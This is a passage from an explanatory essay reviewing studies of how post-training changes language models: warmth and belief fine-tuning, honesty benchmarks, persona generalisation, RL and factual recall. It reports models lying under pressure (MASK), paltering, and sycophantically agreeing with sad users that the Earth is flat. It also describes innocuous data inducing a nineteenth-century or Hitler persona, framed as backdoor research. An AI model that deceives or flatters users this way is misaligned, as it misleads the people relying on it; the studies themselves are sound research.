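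Some leaderboards have begun to change as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and hallucination rate a separate weight of 5% in the company's overall index.

### Training for warmth

Training a model to be friendlier can change the answers it gives, whereas a model that abstains more often still gives the same answers when it does answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging in size from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

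The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, for an overall average of 7.4. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

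Several checks suggest that the models didn't forget that the Earth is round. Four of the five scored about as well as before on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while the small Llama's score fell by 8.6 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, which doesn't change the weights, also lowered accuracy, although less consistently and usually by less.

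The trivia result fits this account less well. A trivia question contains no mistaken belief for a friendly model to go along with, yet the warm models still got more of these questions wrong. MMLU might miss a loss of recall, because the right answer is among the options. The rewriting may also have introduced a few errors, since the researchers checked only 50 rewritten replies against the originals. Retesting the warm models on the trivia questions in multiple-choice form would help. If the gap disappeared, the models would still have stored the answers but would be worse at producing them.

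### Reactions to a late bus

The replies in the warmth study contained many facts, although the researchers tried to keep them unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, used data with almost no factual content. They started from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, a theory in clinical psychology that people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they explain events, what they notice and whether they try. They picked six such beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each.

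For each of six beliefs, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The events and questions were the same for every belief, and fewer than 2% of the reactions used a word that named the belief. Wu and colleagues then took ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights and trained a separate copy of each on each set of reactions.

They tested these versions on a questionnaire written by clinicians, which describes a situation and offers six replies, one per belief. The training data covered only immediate thoughts, but the models also shifted towards the trained belief on questions about other things, such as how they would cope or why something had happened. On those questions, the share of choices matching the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the level expected by chance, to between 31% and 41%.

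The researchers had predicted the effect on factual answers before they tested for it. They took multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and added "I don't know" as an option. They tested three of the ten models, one of which they had trained three times from different random seeds. The versions trained to react as someone incapable gave "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more probability than the versions trained to react as someone capable. On questions that both versions answered correctly without the "I don't know" option, the "incapable" version chose that option about three to six times as often as the "capable" version when it was available.

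This was not a difference in knowledge, at least on those questions. Without the extra option, the two versions scored within about 2 points of each other. Wu and colleagues also asked 200 general factual questions from another dataset as a control. In the Llama and Gemma models, accuracy after training on a negative belief was within 2.5 points of accuracy after training on its opposite. In Qwen3-8B it was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower, so the training may have slightly impaired that model's recall.

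The models had also done more than copy a phrase. "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies and 5 of the 343 "worthless" ones, but training on worthlessness affected abstention less. The "incapable" versions were also more likely to give up on a mathematics problem when told their answer was wrong.

The headline figure is less dramatic than it sounds, for two reasons. It compares the "incapable" version of the model with the "capable" one, so part of the gap could come from the "capable" version abstaining less than the original model did. The researchers also measured the probabilities of fixed options rather than the text a user would see. Even so, training on a few hundred remarks about buses, exams and awkward conversations changed whether a model gave answers that it had available.

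### Saying one thing and believing another

When a warm model tells a sad user that the Earth is flat, an accuracy test records an error, but the test can't show whether the model believes this or would deny it to someone else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inaccuracy from lying. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. It lies when it states something that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept the statement as true.

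To measure B, the researchers ask the model about a claim three times, neutrally. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions, and if the answers conflict, they record no belief. To measure S, they put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, and a prompt might ask for a press statement that would work better with another figure. Another model extracts the figure or the yes-or-no position from each reply, and a program compares the results.

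Lying was common among the models tested, all of which are now old. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many of the remaining replies were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean a perfect match between the two rankings), but they also tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60.

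Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty probably depends on design decisions and fine-tuning as well as on abilities from pretraining. A correlation across different companies' models can't establish that, but it shows that more accurate models can be less honest. A higher score on a factual test may therefore mean only that a model knows more, even if its developer reports the score as progress in honesty.

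The word "lie" is open to dispute, though, because the intent to mislead is written into the benchmark's situations and isn't checked for in the model. A model that writes a misleading press statement on request may be doing what it was asked, as an actor does, and so may a model that repeats a false sentence from its prompt. The benchmark's measure of belief is also fairly limited, since a handful of neutral questions mostly tests recall, but it is enough to test whether training changed knowledge or only assertion. Researchers could ask Ibrahim and colleagues' models the same neutral questions before and after warmth training. If B stayed the same while S changed for sad users, the training would have affected honesty and not knowledge.

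A model can also mislead people without contradicting its beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that takes no account of whether it is true. The study introduces a Bullshit Index to measure this indifference and distinguishes empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). MASK would miss paltering because it counts only explicit falsehoods.

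The study's tests included 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer, made the problem significantly worse. One plausible reason is that people often can't check a claim and prefer the answer that sounds better. Prompting the model to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading with true statements), so reasoning text that helps a model recall a fact may also help it avoid stating that fact plainly.

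### Old names for birds

In all these cases the model still seems to be the same modern assistant, only more timid, more agreeable or less honest. Betley and colleagues described a stranger case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). After they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, it behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it might mention the electrical telegraph when asked about recent inventions.

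A list of bird names doesn't mention the telegraph, so the training data can't have taught the model when it was invented. That information must already have been in the weights, along with a good deal about how people wrote and what they considered new at the time. The training led the model to use this information, whereas we would say that a person who behaved this way had lost more than a century of knowledge.

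A simple way to describe this is to treat the model as a mixture of characters, meaning the many kinds of writer whose text it learned to continue in pretraining:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(c) × P(answer | question, c),

where the sum runs over the characters c. Training can change P(c), which determines who is speaking, or it can change what a given character says. If it changes only P(c), the model has selected a different character, and the present-day writer's knowledge is still there for when that writer comes back.

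A few examples could be enough to switch the model from a present-day writer to a nineteenth-century one. Suppose the model initially gives odds of a million to one in favour of the present-day writer, and that the nineteenth-century writer would use a given old name 90% of the time and the present-day writer 1% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds on the nineteenth-century writer by 90. After four examples, those odds have grown by a factor of about 66 million and favour the nineteenth-century writer by about 66 to 1. Fine-tuning favours whatever makes the examples more probable, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

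The formula does not explain why the model answers like a nineteenth-century writer rather than a present-day writer who likes old bird names. The present-day writer would fit the examples equally well and would answer questions about inventions normally. Perhaps such writers are so rare in the pretraining text that a nineteenth-century writer is the easier option, though this is a guess.

Another experiment in the same paper makes the selection explanation more convincing. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. No single detail was harmful or identified him, yet the model took on Hitler's persona. It could hardly have done so unless it had already stored enough of his biography to connect the details.

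Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that the "incapable" character was available before any training took place. Putting the beliefs in a prompt, instead of training on them, reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. They also measured how training had shifted a model's internal values on one kind of question, and added that shift to the original model. This moved the original model towards the same belief on other kinds of question, by up to 30–60% as much as training had.

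But "only a character" can understate the change, because a character that appears in every conversation is, for the user, what the model is like. When Wu and colleagues replaced the training prompt, about a conversation with a counsellor, with "You are a helpful assistant" or with no prompt at all, the models kept between 44% and 88% of the shift. In Qwen3-8B, training produced effects on abstaining and giving up that no prompt they tried could produce. The models' judgements about other people also changed, including those about someone who never appeared in the training data.

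A direct test could settle what happened to the modern facts. A researcher could have the bird-trained model complete an article about a recent invention, then question it about the same invention after telling it today's date or asking it to answer as a present-day engineer. Correct answers would mean that training had changed only the role the model answers in by default. If the model completed the article correctly but kept naming the telegraph in every role, training would have removed its ability to recall, when questioned, a fact that it still encodes.

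## Can reward training add facts and skills, or only draw them out?

Betley and colleagues trained a model on old bird names, and it took on a role that its weights already contained. Some researchers think nearly all post-training works this way, selecting from what the model learned in pretraining and adding little. Reward training is harder to explain this way, because it has made models much better at mathematics and programming, which looks like more than a change of style.

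### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretrained model can continue an encyclopedia article, a forum quarrel or a patient explanation, and on this view alignment mostly teaches it to write the patient explanation.

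If that is right, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without any RL. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The raters also tended to prefer its answers to those of a similar model trained on 52 times as many examples.

Ratings like these can reward style more than correctness. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the same 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On new problems, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the first copy's 84% of the time and the second's less than 1%.

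Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the number of training examples, D. Accuracy on mathematics, coding and two-step factual questions followed a power law,

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b),

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. Formatting errors levelled off after only 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors went on falling as the researchers added more.

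They also tested the model on 100 news events from after its cutoff. For example, they asked it to name the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. With the event in the prompt, the pretrained model answered 34% of such two-step questions correctly. A copy trained to answer in steps got 71% right, although its training contained no news from after the cutoff. Part of this gain probably came from learning the answer format, because the pretrained model got only 49% of the direct questions right even with the answer in the prompt, and fine-tuning on Zhou and colleagues' general examples raised its two-step score to 48%.

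### Measuring what is superficial

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. The last layer of a language model turns its internal values into a probability for each possible next token. The researchers trained only this layer of the pretrained Llama 2 to imitate the chat version. They counted whatever the model gained this way as superficial, because training the last layer can change which words the model chooses but not how it combines information from earlier in the text.

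The new layer reproduced all of the chat version's gain in safety, nearly four-fifths of its gain on TruthfulQA and 58% of its gain in mathematics. In one problem, someone buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The pretrained model added the three prices and got $203. With the new layer, it multiplied each price by the right quantity but added the results incorrectly and got $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694.

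A single layer may be the wrong place to look, though. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found that retraining it was an inefficient way to improve a model. They restated the hypothesis in terms of information instead. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

C(T, δ | weights) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given the model's weights.

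The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on school mathematics. Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

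This version of the hypothesis is compatible with the power law, since a higher target score can require a longer program. Under this version, post-training also does more than teach format. The pretrained version of a smaller model, SmolLM3, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, it scored higher, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. This may be partly because the post-training included the benchmark's own practice problems.

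However, a short program can still contain new knowledge. The sentence "The Democrats won the House" is 27 bytes, about a twentieth of the Olmo program, but it states the fact that Claude Opus 5 lacks. The amount of information that training adds therefore doesn't show whether any of it is factual. To find that out, researchers have to control which facts the training data contain.

### Rewarding correct answers

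*Beyond Reasoning* reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers used RL to train three open models with seven or eight billion weights on factual questions, which the models had to answer without reasoning first. A larger model compared each answer with the official one, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The researchers removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question, so the rewards contained no information about the test answers.

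They compared RL with three other kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on the official answers. Preference training used fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer. In rejection fine-tuning, a model repeatedly answered the questions and was then trained only on its own correct answers. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly, averaged over the three models.

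| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| Preference training | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| RL | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

RL raised scores by an average of about 27% relative to the starting score, or about 36% without SimpleQA. By this measure, going from 24.8% to 39.1% is a gain of 58%. Training on one set of questions also improved scores on the others, except where SimpleQA was involved. A model with 72 billion weights improved from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the model before RL helped only slightly. Asking that model to think step by step helped more, but less reliably and much less than RL.

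The figures count only correct answers, so they don't show how often a new correct answer replaced an "I don't know". The reward scored abstaining as an error, so some of the gain may come from answers the models could already give but had withheld. If so, RL would have changed what the models assert as well as what they recall.

The failure on SimpleQA probably has to do with how the algorithm learns. It has the model answer each question several times and gives answer i an advantage of

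A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where r_i is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that question and s is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer is wrong, each reward equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. (A tiny constant added to s prevents division by zero.) The models started out with only about 4% of the SimpleQA questions right, so they must often have been in this situation. They may also never have encoded many of these facts, in which case there was nothing to draw out.

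### Which facts came back?

To see which facts RL had recovered, the researchers took test questions from Natural Questions that the models had got wrong. They had each model, before RL, answer every question 128 times with some randomness, and counted the correct answers. When 9 to 16 were correct, the model answered correctly after RL about 52% of the time. When at least 65 were correct, it did so about 84% of the time. Even when none were correct, it answered 6–13% of the questions correctly after RL.

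A model can have a fact in its weights and still not produce it in 128 attempts. If it has a 1% chance of producing the fact each time, there is a 28% chance that it never does. This may explain why training only on the questions that the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts, about 18% of the data, produced 83% of the full gain. Training on an equally large set of questions that it usually got right produced only 31%. During training, the model occasionally answered a hard question correctly, and the reward made that answer more likely the next time.

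The study also used a measure called pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a probability p of being correct, independently of the others, then for that question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose the model has a 5% chance of naming a certain bassist in one attempt (pass@1). Its chance of doing so at least once is 56% in 16 attempts (pass@16) and almost 100% in 256 (pass@256). If RL raises pass@1 to 56%, the new pass@1 equals the old pass@16, while pass@256 hardly changes. The actual results were much like this. After RL, the models did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before, and by 256 attempts most of their advantage over the original models had disappeared. The researchers conclude that RL mainly shifted probability towards facts the models had already stored.

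The results at 256 attempts are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because with that many attempts a model can also get an answer right by luck. Someone who picks days of the year at random has about a 50% chance of hitting your birthday within 256 tries. The separation between training and test questions is stronger evidence. The rewards contained no information about the test answers, so RL could improve those answers only by making better use of what was in the weights.

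For the training questions, however, the marker had the official answers. Its rewards could therefore add facts to the weights, as rewards from a judge with web search could, but only facts that the model sometimes guessed.

### Finding the way to a fact

Models trained to reason before answering can also learn how to search their memory. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 57.95, the medical code for replacing a urinary catheter in one international classification. A reasoning model worked out what the code meant by recalling the right chapter, then the codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and finally the procedure. A model without that training tried to recall the description directly and got it wrong.

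On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. Telling both models to work through the code hierarchy before answering raised V3's score to 71.7% and R1's to 79.2%, which reduced the gap from 23.7 points to 7.5. The instruction contained no medical codes, so V3 must have had much of the information already.

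Released models differ in more than their RL, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts that it got wrong and that were apparently missing from its pretraining text, judging by how often the relevant names occurred together in large text collections. They then tested it on different kinds of fact that it also got wrong but that were common in those collections. RL raised its score on these from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it only to 1%. Some improvement was likely by chance, because the researchers chose facts that the model had missed in three attempts, but that applies equally to both methods.

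Much of the benefit came from training the model on its own recent answers. When it trained on correct answers produced once, at the start, it reached only 2.4%. When it kept producing new answers and training on the correct ones, it reached 9.6%, about as good as full RL. But in *Beyond Reasoning*, a similar method did much worse than RL, so it is still unclear how much a model gains from training against its wrong answers.

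### Does RL teach new skills?

It is harder to tell whether reward training has added a skill than a fact, since a model might develop a skill by practising. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after RL. The trained versions did better when allowed one attempt per problem, but with more attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

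Adding a second question to the bassist example, one the model answers correctly 2% of the time, shows how this can happen. Suppose RL raises the model's chance of answering the bassist question correctly from 5% to 56% but lowers its chance on the second question to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 28%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks each question once, but it can no longer answer the second question.

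Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the RL methods of the time made existing solutions more likely but did not create new ones. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model improved results however many attempts the model was allowed.

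One reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that much longer RL led to strategies that the original model did not find even in many attempts. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and that the model began to get worse.

Another reply is that new skills can come from combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters. One operation might double every letter and another reverse the order, so doing both turns "ab" into "bbaa". The researchers then used RL to train the model on combinations. It learned to carry out combinations it had not seen, including ones of more than two operations. It could also combine operations in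 a different task if it already knew the individual operations there. Supervised training on the same data had none of these effects. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only for tasks the original model can already do fairly well, given enough attempts.

Models seem to learn to combine skills when their training requires it, which helps reconcile these findings with experiments that seem to contradict them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they rarely solved problems requiring two of them together, but the training contained no such problems. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, too, the model failed to combine operations when RL covered only single ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks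 also improved the individual skills, but that practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

This also works outside artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) used RL on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second problem required the answer to the first. A model with four billion weights then solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures, although some structures remained difficult.

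### Where rewards run out

A method that the model never tries is harder to learn than a combination of familiar ones. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic problems in which symbols stood for numbers. In some, the model had to find the result of several steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The researchers taught one copy of a small model to work forwards, another to work backwards and a third to do both. All three then scored about 80% on short problems.

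After RL on longer problems, the copy that knew both methods had learned which one suited each problem and reached at least 95% accuracy. The forwards-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only copy at about 50%, and neither discovered the missing method. The experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion weights and one artificial task, so it is weak evidence about what a much larger model might discover, but it shows why the skills a model starts with matter so much. In *OMEGA*, accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

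Part of the difficulty comes from the formula for the advantage, which gives the model nothing to learn from on a problem it always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by using a teacher model. They found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, had the teacher write solutions to 20 of them, and fine-tuned the first model on these before continuing with RL. They did this three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Sixty solutions can't have covered the test problems, so the models must have learned something more general from them, which RL then made reliable.

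### What can "no new capability" still mean?

By late 2026, systems trained with RL had proved open conjectures. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The models can't have recalled this proof from pretraining, because nobody had written one.

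In one sense, models trained with RL may still have gained no new capability. A pretrained model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, including every correct proof, so RL can always be described as making an existing possibility more likely. But the same could be said of training a program that picks letters at random. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem, so they base their argument on numbers of attempts that someone could actually make, such as 128 or 1,024.

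With a realistic number of attempts, small improvements in steps a model can already perform can determine whether it completes a whole task. Suppose a proof has 30 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises its success rate per step to 95%, it would complete the proof about once in five attempts.

The trained model may only be combining techniques it learned in pretraining. Mathematicians prove many of their theorems the same way, and we don't usually conclude that they have learned nothing since they first met the techniques. It seems more useful to define a capability as what a model can do with the best available prompt and a realistic number of attempts. By this definition, RL can add capabilities, as Yuan and colleagues' experiment suggests on a small scale.

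The proof of the conjecture doesn't show how much RL contributed. Newer systems may also have more weights, better pretraining data, more computing time per problem and better tools. To isolate the effect of RL, a researcher would have to give the pretrained version of the same model the same tools and computing time, and see how close it came to a proof.

### "Check your proof" and a proof checker

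A developer who wants better proofs could write "check your proof before answering" in a prompt or a constitution, which leaves the model to judge its own proof. The developer could also use RL with a reward from a program that checks proofs, so that the verdict comes from outside the model.

The written rule contains no information about which proofs are correct, so the model checks its work with the same weights that produced it. If the model wrongly believes that a theorem applies to all functions, it may use the theorem in a proof and then approve that step. The rule can still help, since spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, and a model may be capable of careful checking that it doesn't do by default.

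Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 10 are correct. When told to check them, it approves 9 of the correct proofs and 54 of the 90 wrong ones. Only 14% of the approved proofs are correct, slightly better than the original 10%. If constitutional training rewarded whatever the model approved, most of the rewards would go to wrong proofs, and training could make the model's mistakes more common. A proof checker would approve only the 10 correct proofs. Rewarding those would make sound steps more likely, including steps the model would have rejected.

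The checker's verdict is outside information in a slightly different sense from an election result. Who won the House depends on how people voted, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on events in the world, so a perfect reasoner could work out the verdict without the checker. The verdict still gives a real model information that it often couldn't have worked out reliably by itself. This is how RL can improve a model's mathematics without any human writing out the solutions.

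What the model can learn depends on what the checker tests. A program that compares only the final answer can reward a lucky guess reached through bad reasoning, while the proof checker Lean verifies every step. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and proof checkers can't verify facts such as who won an election. Rewards can teach a model about the world only if they depend on facts about the world, for instance through the result of a laboratory experiment or an answer key written by someone who knows the facts.

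## What does it take to put new facts into the weights?

A developer who has an answer key can also use it for supervised fine-tuning, which can teach a model even answers it would never have guessed. But the model learns new facts slowly this way and often gets worse at recalling old ones.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They took a version of PaLM 2, an older Google model, that had only been pretrained, and asked it questions about single facts. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's "top answer", which it gave by always picking the most likely next token, and 16 answers generated with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to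 sort the facts into four categories.

| Category | Share of facts | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 24% | Its top answer was always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | 23% | Its top answer was sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | 17% | Its top answer was never right, but a random one sometimes was | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
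| Unknown | 36% | It never gave the right answer | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

These questions test recall, so an "unknown" fact might still be in the weights. But even after fine-tuning, the model got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers in which the share of unknown facts ranged from none to all. The test questions were about different facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. The model learned the known examples within a few passes through the data and the unknown ones much more slowly. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the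 model could reproduce every training answer, and the unknown examples had clearly lowered its test accuracy.

A simple formula describes the pattern fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U.

Accuracy is in per cent, K is the fraction of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is known and half unknown, and after a few passes the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half. Then K is 0.45, U is 0.05, and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. Once the model has learned everything, K and U are both 0.5 and the formula gives 36.4%. The measured accuracy for this mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, so the predicted fall is roughly the right size, but both predicted accuracies are too low.

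When all the training facts were new to the model, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Much of the loss was in the facts the model had known best, where accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data, so learning where a place is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

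Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model was learning to give answers that weren't based on its existing knowledge. In one test, they replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered was then 61.8%, and it no longer fell with longer training. But at the best stopping point the model answered only 59% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model trained on the real answers.

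### What the new facts damage

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on new facts does harm mostly by making the model forget old ones, because the new facts interfere with them. A habit of guessing, by contrast, would be a change in behaviour. The researchers reproduced the effect in newer models by fine-tuning them on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on a separate set of well-known facts reached 93% early on, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

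To find the cause, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets perfectly, but a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 places, the losses were 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of name that were partly code, and 10.3 for realistic names. The realistic names and the codes should have done equal harm if training on unknown facts simply taught the model to guess, or if the weights were running out of room.

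The researchers explain this by treating the model's memory as a table that it searches by similarity. Each place has a key, a vector that represents its name, and the model retrieves a country by matching that key. A training step on a new place then changes the scores for an old one by

η × b × (k_new · k_old),

where η is the size of the step, b is how strongly the step favours a given answer, and the last term measures how similar the two keys are. Suppose the model prefers "Italy" to "Greece" for Milan by 0.6, and that learning a new Greek place closes this gap by 1 times the similarity. The average similarity to real cities was 0.71 for the realistic names and 0.45 for the codes. At those values, learning about Bergadena would move Milan to Greece and learning about the coded place would not. The gap of 0.6 is invented, and the account predicts which new facts do more harm but not how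 much.

To limit this loss of accuracy, the researchers trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy as a teacher. They then continued training on all the facts, with a penalty for giving probabilities that differed from the teacher's. This self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. A developer who doesn't want to add facts can train only the attention part of each block. Trained this way, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

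The model may still encode some of the facts it seems to have forgotten. Kaplan and colleagues note that interference might damage a model's ability to recall a fact without erasing the fact. Giving the fine-tuned model the start of a familiar article, as Calderon and colleagues did, would help show whether it still encodes the old facts.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented people with four facts each, including a university and a main subject. When every fact of one type in the fine-tuning data was new, the model paid less attention to the person's name when answering, which would damage recall, and its accuracy on that type of fact fell by more than half. A few new facts did more harm when the data contained no familiar facts of the same type. Adding a small number of known facts near the end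 of training restored much of the model's attention to names and much of its accuracy.

### New facts in ordinary instruction data

The example answers in ordinary instruction data also contain facts that the model may not know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in 3,468 real conversations into single claims and asked a pretrained model with four billion weights five questions about each factual claim. By their test, the model could reliably recall 79% of these claims. They then had another model rewrite the training answers without the remaining 21%, or replace an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

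Training on the rewritten answers raised the share of correct claims in the model's biographies of 500 people from 36% to 56%. Incorrect claims fell from roughly 9,000 to roughly 2,000, but correct claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. The model declined to write about 252 of the people, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Most users would probably still prefer the model trained on the rewritten answers.

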